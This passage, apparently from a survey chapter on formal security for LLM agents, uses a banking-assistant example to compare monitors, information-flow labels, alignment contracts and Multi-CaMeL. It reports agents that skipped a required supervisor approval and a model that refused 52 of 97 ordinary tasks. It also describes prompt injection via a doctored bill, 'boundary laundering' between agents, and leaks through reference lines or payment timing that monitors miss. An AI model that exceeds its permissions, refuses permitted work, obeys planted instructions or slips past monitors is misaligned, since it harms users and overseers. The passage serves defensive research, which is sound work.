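Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of acceptable runs. For the banking assistant, it could contain every run in which all payments go to the customer's saved payees. If the evaluator scores runs outside $\mathcal{P}$ as 1 and all others as 0, a security proof shows that the attacker's maximum score is zero.

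The proof covers only the options in $\Delta$. If it assumes that every payment goes through one tool, it does not cover an attacker who finds a second way to move money.

The kind of property also matters. Computer scientists call the saved-payee property a safety property because a payment to a stranger violates it at a particular moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. "The assistant eventually pays the electricity bill" is a liveness property. No finite record can show a violation of it, because the assistant might still pay tomorrow.

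### Checking each action before it happens

A reference monitor is a trusted component that checks each action against a policy before the action takes effect. In the banking assistant, it would sit between the executor and the payment tool. Attackers must not be able to change or bypass it, and it should be simple enough for people to review. The monitor would block a payment to a stranger whether a bill misled the planner or the executor was dishonest from the start, because it doesn't need the reason for a payment to check it.

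Some of the monitor's decisions depend on where information came from. If the assistant emails a summary to the customer's accountant, the monitor needs a record of what went into the summary. Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data and copies them to everything derived from that data. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, distinguishes confidentiality labels, which record how sensitive data is, from integrity labels, which record how far to trust it.

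Suppose the bill is labeled "untrusted". Once the planner reads it, the planner's next message is untrusted too, and so is the payment that the executor makes in response. A rule against payments influenced by untrusted text would block payment of the doctored bill, but it would also block payment of an honest one, because the assistant has to read the bill to find out what to pay.

A finer rule checks each part of the payment separately. The payee must come from the customer or her saved list, while the amount may come from the bill. This allows the legitimate payment and blocks payments to the attacker's account. It would also allow a bill for £8,000 instead of £80, unless the bank adds a limit.

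### Did the customer want this action?

The saved-payee rule is easy to check, but it doesn't consider what the customer asked for. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define security relative to the request, the run so far, the agent's memory, the state of the environment and everyone's permissions. An action is secure only if four properties hold:

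| Property | Requirement | A violation at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The request is permissible, and the run as a whole still serves it | The assistant starts switching energy suppliers when asked to pay a bill |
| Action alignment | Each action serves the request | It looks up the customer's medical insurance claims on the way |
| Source authorisation | Instructions come from authenticated sources | It obeys a line in the bill |
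| Data isolation | Information moves only where permissions allow | It tells one customer another's balance |

The attacker can write requests, plant text in outside content and poison the agent's memory, and may know the system prompt and tools. The framework excludes tampering during training and assumes that ordinary logins and access controls exist.

Testing for the properties requires five "oracle" functions. One extracts the objective from the request, two check whether the run and the next action serve it, one identifies which inputs acted as instructions, and one traces inputs to their sources. Siu and colleagues present these as ideals that real systems can only approximate. The framework specifies how a secure agent should behave but doesn't prove that any particular agent is secure.

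There is also a mistake in the formula that combines the properties. Recipes and bills can contain legitimate instructions, so the formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the request. Writing $A$ for "the action serves the request" and $S$ for "the sources are authenticated", two of its conditions are:

$$A \land (S \lor A)$$

This is equivalent to $A$ alone, so the source condition has no effect. In one of the paper's examples, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. The text calls this a violation even though the purchase serves the request, but the formula would accept it if the other conditions hold. The formula could accept the doctored bill for the same reason, if the function judging the action checks only whether the customer wanted her electricity bill paid. A possible repair is to require an authenticated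 source for certain choices, such as the card or the payee, even when the action serves the request.

The framework assumes that each of the agent's actions finishes before the next begins, which may not hold with several agents. Suppose an account holds £100 and two executors check it at the same moment. Each finds enough money for an £80 payment, and each pays. Each decision is correct given what the executor knows, but together the payments overdraw the account. Similarly, a checker might approve an account number in a shared file, and a different agent might change the number before the executor reads it.

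Siu and colleagues list simultaneous actors and changes between a check and an action as open problems. They also leave open how authority passes from one agent to another, which matters even when agents take turns. For example, if the executor treats the planner as its authenticated user, an instruction that the planner copied from a bill looks authorised.

### Rules about what influenced an action

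*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results, without assuming that the run is divided into turns. One event comes before another if the same component produced them in that order, if an agent received the first before producing the second, or if the first is a tool call and the second is its result. Events with no such connection, direct or indirect, count as simultaneous.

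Their monitor, FORGE, checks rules written in Datalog, a logical query language in which every query has a definite answer. One rule blocks an external message $a$ that depends on both untrusted input and secrets:

$$\text{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{ExternalSend}(a) \land \text{Tainted}(a) \land \text{HasSecret}(a)$$

Another rule carries the first label along the graph, and a similar one does the same for secrets:

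$$\text{Tainted}(e) \leftarrow \text{DependsOn}(e,e') \land \text{Tainted}(e')$$

The threat model covers outside content that misleads an agent, and a compromised agent that tries to make another one do something unauthorised. All the agents are outside the trusted part of the system, so the guarantee holds however they behave, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the graph correctly records the events, identities and connections that the policy uses. An attack can go undetected if the graph is missing a connection, and a harmless action may be blocked if the graph includes an unnecessary one.

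A malicious agent that has read nothing untrusted carries no "tainted" label by default. The policy has to label its messages as untrusted, so someone must decide in advance which agents to distrust.

The graph shows which events could have influenced an action, even when agents work in parallel. It doesn't automatically prevent the double payment. Neither £80 payment influenced the other, so a rule based only on each payment's own history would allow both.

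Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of five kinds of agent that answer questions about drug safety. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could use a government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. With FORGE, no unauthorised requests went through. The answers were correct in all 15 runs either way. But these agents had only skipped the approval step. None was compromised, so the test gives no direct evidence about the most distinctive part of the threat model.

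The team also compared two policies on AgentDojo with a single GPT-4o agent. The first labels everything the agent has read and blocks important actions once any of it is untrusted. The second checks individual parts of each action, as the finer rule for the bank does. All four set-ups below also repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results. The figures are percentages.

| Set-up | Attack success | Attack success, not counting blocked attempts | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
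|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 14.1 | 14.1 | 83.7 | 72.5 |
| List of permitted tools | 3.1 | 3.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| FORGE, labels on everything read | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| FORGE, checks on individual parts | 0.9 | 0.2 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

The finer policy was about as secure as the coarser one and completed nearly twice as many tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks was still 21 points lower than with no monitor. The two attack columns differ because AgentDojo counts some attempts as successes even when FORGE blocked every harmful call.

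### A contract with limits

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a guarantee that includes resource limits. Their main example is a group of agents assigned to look for weaknesses in a company's website. The agents may send up to 10,000 requests to the company's addresses, may only read pages, and may send reports only to the operator's dashboard. The attacker controls the website and can plant instructions in it.

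A contract sets out which targets are in scope, which effects it allows, which it forbids, how much of each resource the agents may use, and which kinds of data may go where. The monitor admits an event only if it meets all five conditions. For a resource with budget $B$, the cost of the new event, $e$, plus the cost of everything already admitted must stay within the budget:

$$cost(e) + \sum_{j} cost(e_j) \le B$$

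The central theorem is that the events the monitor lets through always satisfy the contract, whatever sequence the agents propose and even if every agent is malicious. The proof starts from an empty record, which satisfies the contract. At each step, the monitor either blocks the event, which leaves the record unchanged, or adds an event that meets all five conditions. David and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

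The theorem assumes that every relevant effect reaches the monitor, correctly described, before it happens. Most of the difficulty is in this assumption, and Lean can't check whether a real system meets it. When agents create new agents or install new tools, the guarantee continues only if the effects of those new agents and tools also go through the monitor. The operator can't always check a tool in advance either. David and colleagues show that, for sufficiently powerful tools, no program can always tell whether a tool will ever attempt something forbidden.

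For the bank, a contract could limit payments to saved payees and £100 in total. This would stop the second £80 payment, because the monitor puts all events in a single sequence and keeps a running total. The software would have to decide on one payment at a time and add each payment to the total as soon as it was approved. Otherwise, two checks running in parallel could both approve payments against the same unused budget.

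David and colleagues ran no experiments on agents, so they don't report how much useful work the agents could still do under such a contract.

### When secure agents form an insecure group

Proving that each agent is secure may not be enough to prove the system secure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents built with CaMeL, a design that protects a single agent by dividing it into two models. The first model reads the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. The second reads the outside data and supplies values to the program, but it can't call tools. An instruction planted in the outside data can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program, a property called control-flow integrity.

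The team connected three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The first two agents followed their programs, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the outside address.

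Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data and users can make certain simple kinds of request. For example, the planner asks the executor to read a bill, then puts the result into its next instruction.

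Multi-CaMeL splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The instruction is ordinary text that the receiving agent can plan from. The variables hold any values that came from tools, and the planning model never receives them. The software that runs the programs rejects an instruction that depends on a tool result. To request a payment, for example, the planning model would write "pay the payee the amount supplied" and send the payee and the amount as variables.

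The proof works down the hierarchy. Trusted information determines the top agent's program, so it also determines the instructions in that program and the programs that the next agents write from them. Outside data can influence which planned branch the system takes, but it can't add a new one.

To test the design, the team built MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. The banking assistant, for example, has separate agents for transactions, files and account details. The attack figures below are percentages of 949 attacked runs, and the task figures are percentages of 97 ordinary tasks. The task averages are calculated from the rows.

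| Model | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: CaMeL in each agent | Attacks: Multi-CaMeL | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks: Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
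| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 35.5 |

No attack on Multi-CaMeL succeeded, but the experiment alone is weak evidence that it improves on separate CaMeL agents. The difference comes from about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs. Even for these attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% given no successes in 949 runs. The proof is a better reason to expect new attacks of this type to fail, and the experiment is mainly a check that the software behaves as the proof assumes.

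Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further drop in task completion from separate CaMeL agents to Multi-CaMeL as generally modest. It was modest for Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 lost about a third of the tasks it could still complete with separate CaMeL agents. The total drop, measured against performance without CaMeL, is larger. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 20.6 percentage points, even though none of the attacks had worked on it without CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, its rate fell by only 8 points. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it associated them with attacks, which makes its figures harder to interpret. On the other 45, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

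Most of the failures occurred because the agents had to write their programs before seeing any data. If a customer asks the assistant to do everything on an online to-do list, the assistant can't plan the necessary steps without reading the list.

Control-flow integrity alone also doesn't stop the doctored bill. The program might be "read the bill, find the payee and the amount, and pay". An attacker can change the payee without changing any of those steps. CaMeL can enforce a separate policy on the values, such as the saved-payee rule, and Multi-CaMeL keeps the labels needed to apply it across agents. The experiments used no such policy, so they didn't measure how many more tasks one would block.

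### What the guarantees leave out

None of these guarantees prevents a harmful action that the policy permits. In one AgentDojo attack that got past FORGE, the user wanted a highly rated hotel below a certain price, and the attacker asked for the most expensive hotel in Paris on the same dates. FORGE enforced its policy correctly but still allowed the booking, because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the policy didn't check prices or ratings.

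More detailed policies can reduce such gaps, but they also contain more rules that the policy writer could get wrong. *SPA* makes this point about systems that rely on a separate policy for each tool. FORGE can use a language model to translate written rules into Datalog, but nothing guarantees that the translation is correct.

Harmful text may not trigger any action for the monitor to check. In another AgentDojo attack, the attacker wanted the assistant to recommend a particular hotel. The recommendation was only text in the final answer, which FORGE did not examine.

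A monitor can treat sending an answer as an action, but then it needs a way to judge the answer. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the earlier resource-use experiments. A manager asked when the user was free, and OpenClaw's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. A language model flagged these private details, and the second draft gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues describe such checks as "inherently probabilistic". The monitor can guarantee that no flagged answer is sent, but private details could still be disclosed if the model fails to flag them.

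Limits on resources apply only to the resources that the policy counts. Siu and colleagues leave out denial of service because they say standard safeguards largely deal with it. In David and colleagues' contracts, a blocked event adds nothing to the record, so an agent could keep proposing forbidden payments without using up the payment budget. Each proposal would still use the bank's tokens. In a small test of FORGE, one policy raised the average running time from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent made extra model calls after FORGE blocked it. A firm limit on this overhead would require counting model calls, as the token gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* does.

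Information can also leak through a channel that the monitor doesn't examine. A contract may allow an £80 payment to the electricity company without checking the reference line, where a compromised executor could write the customer's balance. David and colleagues' guarantee covers only the data flows that the software declares, not the content of each message. An executor could also leak information about the balance through timing, by paying at nine o'clock if the balance is high and at ten if it is low, to anyone who sees when the payment arrives.

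Multi-CaMeL's software has a related weakness. Suppose a program sets a variable to "low" and changes it to "high" only if an untrusted document contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable stays "low", but that value still depends on the document. The software can miss this dependence and treat the variable as trusted. The proof assumes that the software detects every such case, so the real system may not meet the proof's conditions.

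### Which attack objectives suit a proof?

Of the three main objectives, a limit on resource use is the easiest to state precisely. Checking that a request uses no more than 50,000 tokens requires no judgement about meaning, and a monitor can block the call that would exceed the limit. The limit protects the bank's money but doesn't keep its service working, because a monitor that can only block actions can't make the assistant pay a bill. A deadline would make a missed payment easy to detect, but the monitor still couldn't prevent it. Proving that the service will keep working would require further assumptions, such as capacity reserved for each customer and agents that eventually finish their tasks.

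Privacy is harder to put into rules, though much of it can be. The bank can list who may receive each kind of data, following the norms of contextual integrity, and labels can stay with the data even after an agent rewords it. The guarantee is only as complete as the list and the monitored channels. Secrets that someone can piece together from permitted answers are especially hard to protect, because the policy's author would have to foresee every revealing combination.

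Alignment breaking has two cases, depending on whether the user is honest or malicious. If the user is honest, the bank can write exact rules against many of the harmful actions, such as no payments to unknown accounts and no changes to the password. Monitors work best in these cases. If the user is malicious, the property would have to be something like "the system never helps with a harmful request". Siu and colleagues write this as a condition that the request belongs to a set of permitted objectives, but nobody has a definition of that set that a program can check reliably.

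Checking each action doesn't solve this problem either. In the experiment by Hagag and colleagues, one specialist filled in a fraudulent email and another sent it. A company that allows its agents to email employees would have permitted both steps. A rule against emailing employees would have stopped the fraud, but it would also have blocked legitimate emails to them.
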